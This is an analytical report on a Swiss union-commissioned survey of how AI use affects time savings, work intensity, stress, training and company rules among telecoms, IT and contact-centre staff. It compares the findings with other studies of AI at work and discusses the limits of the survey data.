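**Software development** has one of the clearest time savings in the survey. About 95 people rated it, and those who need less time outnumber those who need more by roughly eight to one. 26% find the work more demanding and 20% find it less demanding, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In total, 46% noticed a change in difficulty, compared with 31% across all activities. Some programmers may find the work harder because they have to check unfamiliar code, while others may find it easier because they get quick explanations of error messages. Experience in the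 job could matter, but Ecoplan didn't publish the ratings by age or length of service.

The results for **customer contact** are less favourable. Of the 81 people who apparently answered, 28 (35%) said it takes less time, but 14% said it takes more, almost double the overall share. Automatic summaries could explain the savings, and the extra time could come from staff being left with the harder calls. If harder calls were the main effect, the demands of the work should have risen noticeably. Fourteen people find the work more demanding and seven find it less demanding, which is weak support for that explanation.

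In technical support and the internal service desk, 20% of ratings indicate lower demands and only 9% higher, although one would expect AI to raise demands there too by removing the easy cases. Its help in finding answers may outweigh that effect.

Judging by the shares in each industry, fewer than half of the 102 people who chose the label "customer contact" work for contact-centre companies. Many of the others work in customer service at telecoms companies, so the ratings don't show how call-centre agents in particular have fared.

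**Network and telecoms operation** has seen the least time saved of all 23 activities. It includes configuring networks, planning capacity and repairing faults at customers' premises, and some of this is physical work that a chatbot can't do. Thirty percent of the people who do this work never use AI for it. Of the 41 whose answers on time apparently count, 25 noticed no change, seven need less time and five need more. If one person had answered "more" instead of "less", equal numbers would have reported needing more and less time.

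## Work intensity, pressure and uncertainty

After the questions on individual activities, Ecoplan asked about the working day as a whole, using the 13 statements that begin "since AI has become more important in my working day".

Of the respondents, 52% said they had become more productive, 49% felt more confident because AI gives them expert support and is always available, and 40% enjoyed their work more. But 49% also multitasked more often, 46% said their work had become more intense, and 44% were more often unsure whether their own or the AI's results contained errors. The statement with the most agreement, at 68%, was that they thought more often about their professional future, which is neither clearly good nor bad.

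The press reported only a few of these figures. The appendix to the final report breaks down the figures for all 13 statements by industry, including six on pressure, stress, rules and rest that the press left out.

| Since AI has become more important in my working day ... | Telecoms | IT | Contact centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have become more productive | 48% | 64% | 47% |
| I feel more confident thanks to AI's support | 47% | 48% | 54% |
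| I enjoy my work more | 40% | 41% | 38% |
| I work on several tasks at once more often | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| Work intensity has increased | 45% | 51% | 47% |
| I feel pressed to deliver results faster with AI's help | 42% | 44% | 42% |
| I feel more time pressure | 36% | 40% | 36% |
| I more often feel overwhelmed or stressed by technological change | 33% | 34% | 31% |
| I more often lack time for breaks | 22% | 27% | 29% |
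| The line between work and leisure is more blurred | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| I am more often unsure whether results contain errors | 43% | 48% | 44% |
| I am more often unsure whether I follow all internal rules | 37% | 40% | 36% |
| I think more often about my professional future | 70% | 68% | 64% |

Productivity is higher in IT. On the other measures, the industries differ by at most nine percentage points, and chance could explain all of those gaps. For example, contact-centre staff most often reported too little time for breaks, but the seven-point difference from telecoms amounts to about four people.

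Call-centre agents and programmers agree closely about pace and pressure, which is a little surprising because their workdays have little in common. AI may affect both groups in similar ways. The answers may also partly reflect general feelings about AI or the employer, and the union's invitations may have attracted people with similar feelings in all three industries. Those feelings alone wouldn't explain why IT stands out on productivity.

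Some people also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from a US polling organisation, this is more common among people with less education and when an interviewer is present. Most respondents here were well educated and filled in the questionnaire alone, so the effect is probably small. It would also raise the figures for both benefits and strains.

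### A faster pace without more time pressure

In every industry, more people reported higher work intensity than reported more time pressure. The difference is 9 percentage points in telecoms and 11 in IT and contact centres. If the same people answered both statements, at least 9% in each industry reported higher intensity but not more time pressure. Some of them may have been reporting a welcome time saving.

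Fewer people said that work interfered with their rest. Between 22% and 29% lacked time for breaks more often, and 24% to 29% found the line between work and leisure more blurred. By the same reasoning, at least 18% in each industry reported higher intensity without a greater shortage of breaks. The faster pace may still tire people who take all their breaks.

The statement about pressure to deliver faster with AI didn't specify the source of that pressure, which could be a manager, customers, quicker colleagues or the respondent's own ambition. Most respondents believe others expect them to use AI, but only 42% to 44% feel pressed to deliver faster with it, so many apparently don't take the expectation as a demand for speed.

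ZHAW's *Factsheet IAP Studie 2025* (2025) suggests that higher expectations are one source of pressure. Most of the generative AI users in the study said the tools were a relief, but some felt that others now expected more of them because tasks took less time. Some experts interviewed by Ecoplan also thought that pace, parallel tasks and checking could increase even where AI saves time.

In contact centres, AI also allows companies to analyse more calls and more features of each call. The experts said this can help with quality control but can also increase the pressure to perform and make staff feel watched. The survey had no statement about monitoring. Contact-centre staff reported about as much pressure as everyone else, so any extra pressure from monitoring doesn't show up in these figures.

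Between 31% and 34% of respondents felt overwhelmed or stressed more often by "technological changes", which could include a new ticketing system as well as AI. Syndicom writes that half of respondents find the rising pressure to perform and adapt a burden, but this figure matches none of the published results on pressure or stress.

### More confidence and more doubt

The findings that 49% feel more confident and 44% are more often unsure are compatible because they concern different things, although the German statements use forms of the same word, *sicherer* (more confident) and *unsicher* (unsure). A support agent may feel more confident with a difficult customer because she can ask an AI assistant about an unfamiliar tariff, but still wonder whether the answer is right. She wouldn't have had that doubt about the official price list.

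AI tools make mistakes, so people who are less sure of a result than before may be taking proper care. Their doubt becomes a problem when they have no time to resolve it. Ecoplan notes that formal approval by a human offers little protection if workload or time pressure makes careful checking almost impossible.

The survey had no questions about whether people had enough time to check results or how often they found errors, so it can't distinguish sensible caution from doubts that people have to ignore. Comparing each person's answers on errors and time pressure would give a first indication.

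Between 36% and 40% were also more often unsure whether they were following all internal guidelines and compliance requirements. An employer can do more about this uncertainty than about doubts over a tool's accuracy, because it can tell staff which data they may enter into which tool but can't promise them that the tool's answer will be correct.

### Frequent users and everyone else

Ecoplan also compared people by how often they use AI. Frequent users are those who use it daily or several times a week.

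| Since AI has become more important in my working day ... | Frequent users (about 390) | Less than once a week (about 36) | Never (about 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have become more productive | 58% | 14% | 0% |
| I feel more confident thanks to AI's support | 55% | 19% | 0% |
| I enjoy my work more | 44% | 17% | 4% |
| I work on several tasks at once more often | 52% | 26% | 19% |
| Work intensity has increased | 49% | 26% | 28% |
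| I feel more time pressure | 38% | 20% | 31% |
| I feel pressed to deliver results faster with AI's help | 42% | 25% | 54% |
| I more often feel overwhelmed or stressed by technological change | 33% | 31% | 31% |
| I am more often unsure whether results contain errors | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| I think more often about my professional future | 69% | 67% | 58% |

The comparison leaves out the about 34 people who use AI once a week. Their answers, worked out from the totals, seem to have been much like those of the frequent users, though rounding makes this uncertain.

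Benefits depend heavily on use. None of the non-users said they had become more productive or more confident, which suggests that they didn't simply agree with every statement.

Frequent users were also more likely to say their work had become more intense, though the gap is smaller. About 49% said so, compared with about 16 of the 60 occasional users and non-users (27%). In a random sample, the margin of error for this 22-point gap would be about 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Multitasking follows a similar pattern.

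The share of people who more often feel overwhelmed or stressed by technological change is almost the same in all three groups. Frequent AI users apparently work faster and handle more tasks at once, but they don't find the changes more overwhelming than people who rarely or never use AI.

Occasional users and non-users reported more strains than benefits. About 16 reported higher work intensity, and only five reported higher productivity. Colleagues who use AI may be adding to their strain, while the tools give them little help. Colleagues' AI use could also explain why 36% of non-users are more often unsure about errors, since the survey statement covers AI results as well as their own.

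Oddly, 14 of the 26 respondents who don't use AI feel pressed to deliver results faster with its help. One explanation is that they feel pressure to start using it. A manager might ask why a report isn't ready when a colleague can produce one in minutes with AI. At least six of the 14 didn't report more time pressure. That fits this explanation, because people can feel pushed to use a tool without being short of time.

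Other explanations are possible. Higher targets may apply to everyone, and some employees may refuse to use AI because they resent being pushed. Employees who never use AI but still completed a survey about it may also have unusually strong views on it.

The group of non-users is so small that its difference from frequent users is within the margin of error. Its 29-point difference from occasional users slightly exceeds the margin of about 24 points, but 13 statements and three groups allow 39 comparisons, and about two of those would exceed the margin by chance alone. The result is a good reason to ask non-users what kind of pressure they feel, but it doesn't establish that they feel more pressure than others.

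### How many people report both a gain and a strain

The totals give only a range for how many people reported both higher productivity and higher intensity. If a share *a* of a group agrees with one statement and a share *b* with another, the share who agree with both is at least *a* + *b* − 100% (or zero if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*.

| Group | More productive | Higher intensity | Both, at least | Both, at most |
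|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 52% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| Frequent users | 58% | 49% | 7% | 49% |
| IT | 64% | 51% | 15% | 51% |
| Telecoms | 48% | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| Contact centres | 47% | 47% | 0% | 47% |

Across the whole sample, 52% and 46% add up to 98%, so possibly nobody reported both. Among frequent users, 58% and 49% add up to 107%, so at least 7% must have reported both. In IT the minimum is 15%. These minimums hold only if everyone in the group answered both statements, and rounding could lower each by a percentage point.

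The figures for frequent users also show that some respondents reported both. Seven percent of the roughly 390 frequent users is about 27 people, or between 5% and 6% of all respondents.

The real share is probably well above that. If the two answers were unrelated, 24% of all respondents (0.52 × 0.46) and 28% of frequent users would report both. The actual overlap could be larger, because people whose jobs AI has changed a lot may notice both effects, or smaller, because people who like AI may agree with the pleasant statements and reject the unpleasant ones.

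Ecoplan has the answers needed for a cross-tabulation but did not publish one. If few people report both, AI mainly helps some employees and strains others, who may need better tools, training or different tasks. If many report both, the same people are producing more at a faster pace, and it becomes more important to ask what they get in return.

### Why thinking about the future isn't the same as fear

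The 68% who think more often about their professional future are the largest group in this part of the survey, and their answer is the hardest to interpret. In its English summary, Ecoplan names concern, interest, new opportunities and a general need for orientation as possible reasons, but responses to this statement don't show which applied.

A technician who expects to lose his job and a programmer who hopes to move into AI development could both agree with the statement. Someone who had never thought about the subject and now does so twice a year could also agree, because "more often" doesn't specify a frequency. Netzwoche wrote of fear of job loss in its introduction, but noted further down that the thoughts could be positive or negative.

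Comparing the groups doesn't settle the matter. Agreement was 69% among frequent users, 67% among occasional users and 58% among non-users, but the non-user group was so small that its lower figure could easily be due to chance. If fear of replacement were the main reason, contact-centre staff might be expected to agree more, since Avenir Suisse considers their work easier to replace. Their agreement was the lowest of the three industries, at 64%, though this gap could also be due to chance.

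Other answers suggest both worry and interest, which the same person may feel at once. Of the 87 managers, 47% said that dealing with fears in their team was a concern. Of all respondents, 36% were interested in moving towards a new or changed AI role but had taken no concrete steps.

Among frequent AI users, 69% think about the future more often and 44% enjoy their work more, so at least 13% do both. This group may still be worried, since people can enjoy a job and fear losing it.

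A clearer survey would have separate questions on how likely respondents think they are to lose their job to AI, how much this worries them, and whether they see new opportunities. Without those questions, the 68% figure shows only how many respondents think more about their future, not what they expect.

### Did AI cause the rise in intensity?

The statements also differ in how they link a change to AI. Some describe AI's role in the change, such as feeling more confident "because" AI provides support or feeling pressed to deliver faster "with the help of" AI. Others give only its timing. For example, "Since AI has become more important in my working day, work intensity has increased" is true if intensity rose over that period, whatever the reason.

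Ecoplan also writes that AI made 52% of respondents more productive and that 68% think more about their future because of AI. The survey statements behind both figures used only the word "since" and did not name AI as the cause. Most respondents probably had AI in mind, as the whole survey was about it, but the wording did not require this.

Of the non-users, 28% reported higher intensity, against 49% of frequent users. This comparison is too weak to attribute 28 points to a general trend and the other 21 to AI. Only about 25 non-users answered, and in a random sample of that size, 28% would be consistent with a true share anywhere between roughly 10% and 46%. The non-users may also do different jobs from the frequent users.

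Even a reliable difference between users and non-users wouldn't show whether the AI use or the intense work came first. Ecoplan notes that frequent use may lead to good experiences, but that people who find AI helpful may also use it more. Strain, too, could be either a result of AI use or a reason for it. An employee with too much to do has a good reason to try a tool meant to save time, and would then be counted as a frequent user with intense work.

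Ecoplan could also compare work intensity between the roughly 260 daily users and the 130 or so who use AI several times a week. If intensity were clearly higher among daily users, a link with AI would be more plausible, though busy people turning to AI could produce the same pattern.

Asking people to look back adds another uncertainty. For *Problems and pitfalls of retrospective survey questions in COVID-19 studies*, Hipp, Bünning and colleagues (2020) asked 1,486 people in Germany twice, roughly four weeks apart, about their working hours and health before the pandemic. The averages hardly changed, but many individuals gave different answers the second time.

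People answered more consistently about evening and night work than about their health. The agreement scores were 0.68 and 0.63 for working times and between 0.35 and 0.41 for physical and mental health, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score for pace of work probably falls in between, since people's answers about it depend partly on fact and partly on feeling.

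Such errors can also make a deterioration look smaller than it was, as Hipp and colleagues point out. In the German survey, people whose situation had deteriorated between the two interviews tended to remember the time before the pandemic as worse than they had in the first interview. If employees similarly adjust their memories to a faster pace, the 46% could be too low. But the German survey asked what the past situation was, while Ecoplan asked directly whether things had changed, so the same bias may not apply.

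If Syndicom repeats the survey, it could ask how fast people work now and how much time they have for each task, on a scale from too little to more than enough. Following the same people from then on would also show whether their work speeds up after they start using AI more often or was already speeding up before.

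## Training, company rules and planning by managers

According to Ecoplan, 87% of respondents learn to use AI by trying things out at work, 65% learn from colleagues, and 55% learn from videos, blogs and other material they choose themselves. Far fewer learn through training organised by their employers. 7% said they had hardly engaged with AI.

Ecoplan also asked people what they would like their employer to offer. The table shows each wish next to the closest way of learning that people already use.

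| Way of learning | Use it now | Would like it from their employer |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops and courses | 30% (internal) | 56% (practical, on specific topics) |
| Employer's learning materials | 34% | 34% |
| Exchange with colleagues | 65% | 34% (at regular meetings) |
| External courses | 15% | 22% (extensive ones) |
| Coaching or mentoring | 3% | 24% |
| Trying things out | 87% | 40% (fixed time budget during working hours), 35% (suitable tasks that explicitly involve AI) |

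Although the two columns don't match exactly, at least 26% of respondents want a workshop and haven't had one in their company, since 56% want workshops and only 30% have attended internal ones. The share could be higher, because someone who has been to one workshop may want another. For coaching, the same calculation gives at least 21%.

Of all respondents, 11% wanted none of these offers. People who use AI every day chose many of the offers more often than people who rarely or never use it. Ecoplan didn't ask why, but daily users may be more aware of what they still don't know, or they may be more interested in the subject.

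The Syndicom study also didn't ask whether existing training was any good. The wish for workshops could mean that there are too few, that the existing ones are poor, or that people found them useful and want more.

### Learning takes time too

Trying out new tools at work can make the day more intense if the employer sets no time aside for it. Suppose an employee with a 40-hour week spends two hours getting to know a new AI assistant, and her deadlines stay the same. She has 38 hours left for 40 hours of work, so she has to work about 5% faster. If the assistant already saves her an hour that week, she still has to fit 39 hours of work into 38. The pressure eases only later, when she knows the tool and it saves her three hours a week, provided that her manager doesn't fill those hours with new work and the company doesn't replace the assistant.

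This inference uses invented numbers, and the survey doesn't test it. Respondents didn't say how many hours they spend on learning, whether they do it during working hours, or whether anyone adjusts their targets in the meantime. People may also do some of their learning in the evening, especially with videos and blogs. That would take up their free time without increasing the pace of work during the day.

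The inference fits what Ecoplan found in the literature and heard from its experts: employees need time, suitable tools and concrete tasks to learn on. It also fits the finding that 40% want a fixed time budget for self-study and for trying out AI tools. Ecoplan could check whether these people report higher work intensity than the others. Even if they do, they might want the time because they are already overstretched for other reasons, so a repeat survey should include a direct question about whether the employer sets time aside.

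Some employers already set aside time for training in general. According to Swisscom's *Mitarbeitende in der Schweiz*, the company gives its staff five training days a year, and they used an average of 3.9 in 2024. Many respondents presumably work at Swisscom, so some of those who want a time budget may already have one that they don't fully use. Staff may have left days unused because they saw no need for more training or because they couldn't get away from their work. A training day is also better suited to a course than to trying out a new tool for half an hour during a busy workday.

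### More judgement, and often a broader job

Most respondents (84%) consider it important to know how to use AI safely and in line with data protection, for example which data they may enter. Writing clear requests (81%) and understanding how the tools work (80%) rank next, followed by handling data and data quality (71%) and assessing and choosing suitable tools (64%).

Views on the importance of choosing tools differ between industries by more than chance would normally produce. In IT, 74% call this important, compared with 42% in contact centres, where the employer probably decides which software everyone uses. Understanding how the tools work matters to 93% in IT and 70% in contact centres.

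Ecoplan then asked which general skills had become more or less important since the use of AI increased. The skills most often rated more important were analytical and critical thinking and willingness to learn and adapt to new technology, at 76% each. These shares exclude people who couldn't judge, and would be roughly 67% to 71% of all 492 respondents.

About half said that solving complex problems, communicating clearly, coming up with ideas and applying knowledge in new situations had become more important. For teamwork, empathy and resolving conflicts, about half saw no change in importance, a third saw an increase and a tenth saw a decrease.

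In their own words, respondents stressed the importance of checking AI results, judging sources and recognising wrong or invented statements. This takes knowledge of the subject. A support agent can only notice that an AI assistant has made up a tariff if she roughly knows the real ones. The experts likewise told Ecoplan that specialist knowledge isn't losing importance.

The 76% figure is compatible with the activity ratings, only 20% of which indicated higher demands, because a skill can become more important without the whole activity becoming more difficult. Someone who writes reports, for example, may need more critical thinking to check a draft but less effort to produce it.

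Asked about their job profiles, 43% said they need both a broader understanding of different tasks and in-depth specialist knowledge. Another 37% saw no clear change so far, 10% said their profile was becoming broader, and 9% said it was becoming more specialised. Ecoplan describes the 43% as a simultaneous broadening and deepening, but these respondents said they *continue* to need in-depth knowledge, which doesn't mean they need more of it. For example, a network engineer could choose this answer if they need to know as much about networks as before and now also have to understand what an AI assistant does with the fault reports. The clearer result is that 53% need a broader understanding than before, with or without more specialisation.

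### More interest in AI roles than preparation for them

Some people want to move into a new or changed role involving AI, such as AI builder, AI product owner or AI integration specialist. Fourteen percent of all respondents are already training for such a role, and 8% plan to do so soon. Another 36% are interested but have taken no concrete steps, and 41% say it isn't an issue for them at the moment.

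Syndicom writes on its study page that there is "even greater interest in targeted preparation" for these roles than in workshops and time for learning. Ecoplan instead compares the many people interested in such roles with the fewer who are preparing for them. The 36% may lack time, money or a suitable course, or may not be interested enough to act. Their company may also have no such job to offer, since Ecoplan didn't ask employees whether these roles exist where they work.

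Of the 87 managers in the sample, 40% reported new roles for integrating AI into systems and processes, 39% reported new data roles, and 38% reported new roles in AI training or coaching. About a quarter had seen no new AI roles. These figures are a poor guide to the number of openings, because a manager who had noticed one new post would give the same answer as one who had seen a whole new department.

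Just over half of the managers (53%) had seen no increase in the professional experience required for jobs in their area. A quarter saw higher requirements for senior positions, 23% for management, 20% for entry-level positions and 18% for junior and mid-level ones. The 20% amounts to about 17 managers, but it matters because people looking for their first job can't offer professional experience.

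In IT, 45% of managers (nine out of 20) saw higher requirements for senior positions, compared with 21% (eight out of 39) in telecoms. Even this gap could just about be due to chance.

### Rules, as far as employees know them

Of all respondents, 60% said their company clearly regulates the use of AI, with specific instructions on tools, areas of use or tasks. About a quarter know of general rules or guidelines without such details, and 9% said AI is allowed with very few or no rules.

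For sensitive data in external AI tools, the answers were as follows. People could choose more than one.

| How the company deals with sensitive data in external tools | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Binding written guidelines | 74% |
| Training and awareness measures | 54% |
| Technical blocks on risky tools | 33% |
| Only the general data protection rules | 8% |
| Don't know | 9% |

Ecoplan counted employees rather than companies, so its results don't establish Netzwoche's conclusion that most companies had already developed rules for AI. About 295 of the respondents work in companies with more than 10,000 staff, and many of them are probably describing the same few sets of rules. Employees of larger companies also reported clear rules more often than those of smaller ones.

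The answers also depend on what employees have noticed. They usually receive written guidelines by email or in a training course, but may only discover a technical block when they try to open the tool. The 33% could therefore be too low.

Depending on the industry, 36% to 40% of respondents reported doubts about compliance, which even clear rules may not remove. All of these respondents could belong to the 40% of the sample who didn't report clear rules. Ecoplan could check by comparing the two answers. If many of those with doubts do work under clear rules, the rules may be too long or too hard to apply to a particular case.

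Several experts thought that banning external tools wasn't enough and that people need safe, practical alternatives for trying out AI. They also described large differences between companies. Some big ones have protected internal systems, risk classes, specialist units and ethics committees, while others introduce AI case by case in pilot projects.

All these rules concern data that employees enter into a tool. The survey did not cover data that AI systems may process about employees. A call-centre agent could know which customer details she is allowed to paste into a chatbot without knowing whether another system is analysing her calls.

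### What people expect from their employer

About 93% of respondents consider clear legal and ethical guardrails important, and just as many want balanced information about opportunities and risks. Many also value time and money for training. Agreement this high hardly distinguishes one group of employees from another, and respondents can call something important without giving anything up for it.

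Syndicom presents these answers as criticism, writing on its study page that respondents "point to a lack" of information, guidelines and resources for training. But the question was only how important these things are, and someone whose employer already provides them can still call them important. At least 53% of respondents both reported clear rules on AI use and called guardrails important. Their companies may still lack ethical guidelines in particular, but the survey can't show that.

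The gaps are clearer from a separate question about what additional support people would need, to which 55% chose practical help with using AI in their own work, 34% access to suitable tools, and 31% someone to turn to with questions. In the open answers, some asked for more insight into what the company automates and how, and some wanted to be able to do without AI in certain situations. People who never use AI were much more likely to say they needed no further support. They may be content without it, or they may not intend to start using AI.

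Of the respondents, 74% consider it very or fairly important that employees can take part, for example in feedback rounds or by helping to design AI processes. Some 71% say the same about involving the social partners when an AI application directly affects employees. At least 45% therefore value both, and the three-point difference is too small to suggest that people prefer one to the other.

Even among people whom a union had invited to take part, almost three in ten did not rate the social partners' involvement as important. The result still gives some support to Syndicom's demand for stronger participation rights.

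There is also a practical argument for asking employees early, because they know the unusual cases and typical mistakes in their work. The experts told Ecoplan that this can help companies spot unsuitable applications and adapt others. How far companies already consult employees early is unknown, because the survey had no questions about existing forms of participation or what the social partners do in them.

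### What managers know about the plans

Only the 87 respondents with a management role answered the questions on strategy. Ecoplan calls them "executives" in its English summary, but the group includes anyone who manages staff, with team leaders counted the same as members of the executive board.

Managers' main concerns about AI relate to everyday work. Of the managers, 62% are concerned with data protection, compliance and confidential information, 60% with making staff aware of opportunities and risks, 55% with quality assurance, and 43% with their employees' lack of AI knowledge. They use AI cautiously in their own management tasks, more to prepare conversations, write feedback or communicate with the team than to recruit people, assess performance or set targets.

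On planning, the managers know much more about how their company wants to use AI than about what will follow from it for employees.

| Does the company have ... | Yes | Partly | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an overall strategy for where and how to use AI? | 36% | 38% | 8% | 17% |
| a plan for which skills and job profiles will matter in future? | 23% | 22% | 10% | 45% |
| transparent steering of how structures and work processes should change? | 10% | 24% | 24% | 41% |

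Of the managers surveyed, 74% know of a full or partial strategy, 45% of full or partial skills planning, and 34% of at least partly transparent management of changes to structures and processes. The sample is small, but the gap between the first figure and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

The other companies may still have a plan. Ecoplan points out that a plan may be known only to certain people, apply only to some parts of the company, or not have been widely communicated. The share with full or partial skills planning would be 90% if every manager who answered "don't know" worked for a company with such a plan, and 45% if none did.

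In one passage, Ecoplan writes that planning for the use of AI is further advanced than planning for the consequences. Elsewhere it makes only the weaker claim that the managers see planning for the use of AI more often, which is all the answers support.

Many managers answered "don't know" to the questions on skills and on structures and processes. On skills, about 48 gave a definite answer, and 39 of them said there was at least a partial plan. Few were aware that their company had none, so the problem may largely be communication. On structures and processes, 21 of the about 51 managers who gave a definite answer said no, so more companies may have nothing in place.

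The third question asked managers whether their company has a *transparent* process for changing how people work. A manager who answers "don't know" can hardly find the process transparent, so the answer suggests that any such process isn't visible enough, though it leaves open whether one exists.

Of the 39 managers who knew of a skills plan, 20 said that it fully provides for developing employees' skills and 14 said that it partly does. Only 12, or 14% of all the managers surveyed, said that the company makes the plan fully transparent to employees, while 23 said partly and four said not at all.

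## What other surveys and interviews with workers find

Ecoplan interviewed seven experts for the Syndicom study, and they suggested how work could become more intense even where AI saves time. The experts were Lisa Lamanna Merkt of Swisscom, Melanie Wagner of Sunrise, Christian Ecknauer of the service company Capita Europe, Daniel Mally of a Swiss contact-centre provider, Rebecca Brauchli of ZHAW, the learning specialist Jürg Gabathuler and the economist Christian Gschwendt.

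None of the seven spoke as a call-centre agent, technician or programmer, so they were mostly describing other people's work. Ecoplan also rarely says how many of them made a particular point. Their accounts are most useful as possible explanations, which the survey could test only in part.

| What the experts described | Closest question in the survey | What the answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
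| A faster pace | Has work intensity increased? | Whether saved time led to the faster pace |
| More tasks in parallel | Do you multitask more often? | Whether AI is the reason |
| More checking | Are you more often unsure about errors? | How long people spend checking |
| Routine cases disappear and hard ones remain | Has the activity become more demanding? | Whether the mix of cases has changed |
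| AI analyses more calls | None | Whether staff feel watched |

The loss of routine cases is the hardest of these to detect. Suppose a support agent spends 400 minutes a day on the phone and takes 30 simple calls of 6 minutes and 10 hard ones of 22 minutes. A chatbot then handles two-thirds of the simple calls, so half of the calls that reach her are hard. Her average call now lasts 14 minutes instead of 10. If there is always another caller waiting, she takes about 29 calls a day, and about 14 of them are hard, up from 10.

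She has fewer calls and more time for each, so she could truthfully disagree that her work has become more intense. But she deals with four more difficult customers a day than before, with fewer easy calls in between. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a question about pace can miss this kind of strain entirely.

Call analysis could make staff feel watched even if their work stayed the same. Ecoplan counts recordings of conversations and data on staff among the most sensitive material for AI to process, because they raise questions of transparency and proportionality as well as data protection. The companies it spoke to disagreed on these questions.

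The experts saw benefits too, including less follow-up work and better information. They mostly described companies adding AI to existing processes step by step, but one interviewee openly hoped to handle the same volume with fewer staff.

### Relief and rising expectations among daily users

Researchers at ZHAW heard a more favourable account from people who already used generative AI daily at work, the only people eligible for their study. For *Generative KI bei der Arbeit*, Majkovic, Kornfeind and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 professionals and managers, 29 in Switzerland and one in Germany, for about an hour each between October and December 2025. Eighteen used generative AI for 15 to 60 minutes a day and 12 for longer.

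Of the 30 participants in the ZHAW study, 26 work in small or medium-sized companies and half have management duties, whereas most Syndicom respondents work for very large employers and fewer than one in five manage staff. The ZHAW study also left out anyone who had tried AI and given up on it, which probably makes the results look better.

The researchers asked whether AI mainly relieved people or put them under additional pressure. Most felt relieved, some felt both, and a small group mainly felt pressure. Respondents had to weigh the good against the bad, whereas those in the Syndicom survey could agree separately with a statement about productivity and one about intensity. The two results are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Someone who works faster, feels more rushed and is still glad to have the tool would count as relieved in the researchers' study but could report both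 effects in the Syndicom survey.

People who felt pressure attributed it mainly to rising expectations about pace and output, and to having to keep up with the technology. They mentioned competition and denser work less often. One participant felt more relief than pressure, because AI still gave its users an advantage over colleagues who refused it. This person thought employers would expect more output once everyone used AI.

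According to this argument, early users of AI get relief, and the pressure comes later, as use spreads. If one member of a team of five uses AI to write her weekly report in half the time, she gains a free afternoon. If all five do so, their manager may notice and ask for ten reports a week instead of five. Each person is then as busy as before, and anyone who didn't use AI would have twice as much to write.

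Many of the interviewees were probably still in the early phase, since Majkovic and colleagues found that team members often differed in how much they used AI. The Syndicom respondents may be further along, because most of them use AI every week and presumably have colleagues who do too. Nobody has followed the same teams long enough to check this, and differences in jobs or employers could explain the contrast equally well.

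### What people do with the time they save

The ZHAW interviewers also asked what people did with the time they saved, which the Syndicom survey did not cover. People mostly said they moved on to other tasks or did more of the same work. "We simply do more in less time," one of them said. Some used the time to improve the quality of their work or develop their own skills. Few spent it talking to colleagues or trying out new uses of AI.

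Managers often knew little about the time savings. Only a few workers had discussed them with their managers, in some cases because the managers had little experience with AI themselves. When workers did raise the subject, companies tended to include the savings in their planning right away. One person said that the company had already factored in the efficiency gain and that the workload was rising with it.

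After a while, the extra work can become part of the job. About half of those interviewed thought that losing AI would clearly impair their work, and the other half thought they could cope well. One interviewee said they could no longer get through their "new workload" without it, which implies their workload had grown. The 25% of Syndicom respondents who could hardly manage without AI may include people whose workload has grown in the same way.

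Workers sometimes welcome more work. Just over half of the ZHAW participants felt that AI had made their work more valuable, for example by improving the results or letting them hand over tasks they considered pointless. People who enjoy the new tasks may take on more than is good for them, and a survey question about enjoyment would miss that.

ZHAW's *KI bei der Arbeit* (2026), the press release on the study, describes generative AI as turning from an efficiency tool into a driver of structural change as use increases. The interviews don't support this claim. The researchers interviewed each person once and included only daily users, so they couldn't observe what happens when someone starts to use AI more.

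In autumn 2024, the university ZHAW surveyed 426 professionals and managers online, including people who rarely used AI. Majkovic and colleagues found that heavier use went with signs of a faster pace and less exchange with colleagues. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the survey is mainly of historical interest, but it shows that Swiss researchers had noticed the link with pace well before the Syndicom study.

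The later interviews suggest how colleagues come to talk to each other less. One participant turned to AI while preparing workshops when colleagues had no time, and thought this might lead to asking them less often. Talking to a colleague takes time but also gives a short break from the screen, so replacing it with a quick query could make the day both more productive and more tiring. The researchers didn't test this.

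### Eight months inside a technology company

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed and interviewed workers at a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They reported first results in a Harvard Business Review article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they spent two days a week on site and conducted about forty interviews with staff from areas such as engineering, product development and design.

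*Those thinking AI will reduce their workloads might be mistaken* (2026), by disassociated, quotes researchers who found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more hours of the day, often without being asked.

The researchers also saw people working on several things at once. Employees wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, ran several AI agents in parallel, or returned to tasks they had long put off because AI could handle them in the background. Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted this passage on his blog, had noticed the same effect in his own work and found the extra productivity exhausting.

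This gives a clearer idea of what the Syndicom respondents may have meant by multitasking, which about half of them reported. A programmer used to wait while a program compiled or a test ran. With three agents at work, she can check the first one's code while the second is still writing, and then give the third its next instruction. She loses the natural pauses that waiting gave her, and she has to remember what she asked each agent to do. This can happen even if her manager doesn't change any deadlines.

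Employers set targets and staffing levels, but both this study and the ZHAW interviews suggest that employees often fill saved time with more work before the employer decides how to use it. That choice may not be entirely free. Someone who expects the company to judge her by output, or who worries about her job, may take on more work without being told to.

The German health insurer Pronova BKK also found that saved time often turns into new tasks. According to its white paper *Warum KI-Nutzung im Job mehr als ein Effizienzthema ist*, based on a survey about work in 2025, many users save around six hours a week on average but spend little of that time resting. Almost half of employees feel overwhelmed by using AI, a larger share than the third of Syndicom respondents who more often felt overwhelmed or stressed by technological change, but the questions differ. Pronova BKK uses the figures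 to argue for healthier ways of working with AI, so it has a reason to emphasise the strain.

Unlike a large survey, the Berkeley study examined one workplace closely, so it provides little evidence about others. A young technology company may attract people who like to take on more, and this one may have been growing busier anyway. The researchers had no similar company without AI to compare it with. They described the work as still in progress, so their claim that AI "consistently intensified" work applies to what they saw in this company and shouldn't be generalized to other offices.

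The organisation Inspiring Workplaces posted their article in March 2026 under a new title, *AI Is Increasing Workload, Not Reducing It*. This is the same confusion between intensity and workload that appeared in coverage of the Syndicom study, but here the new title is defensible because the researchers saw employees take on additional tasks as well as work faster.

### What larger surveys find

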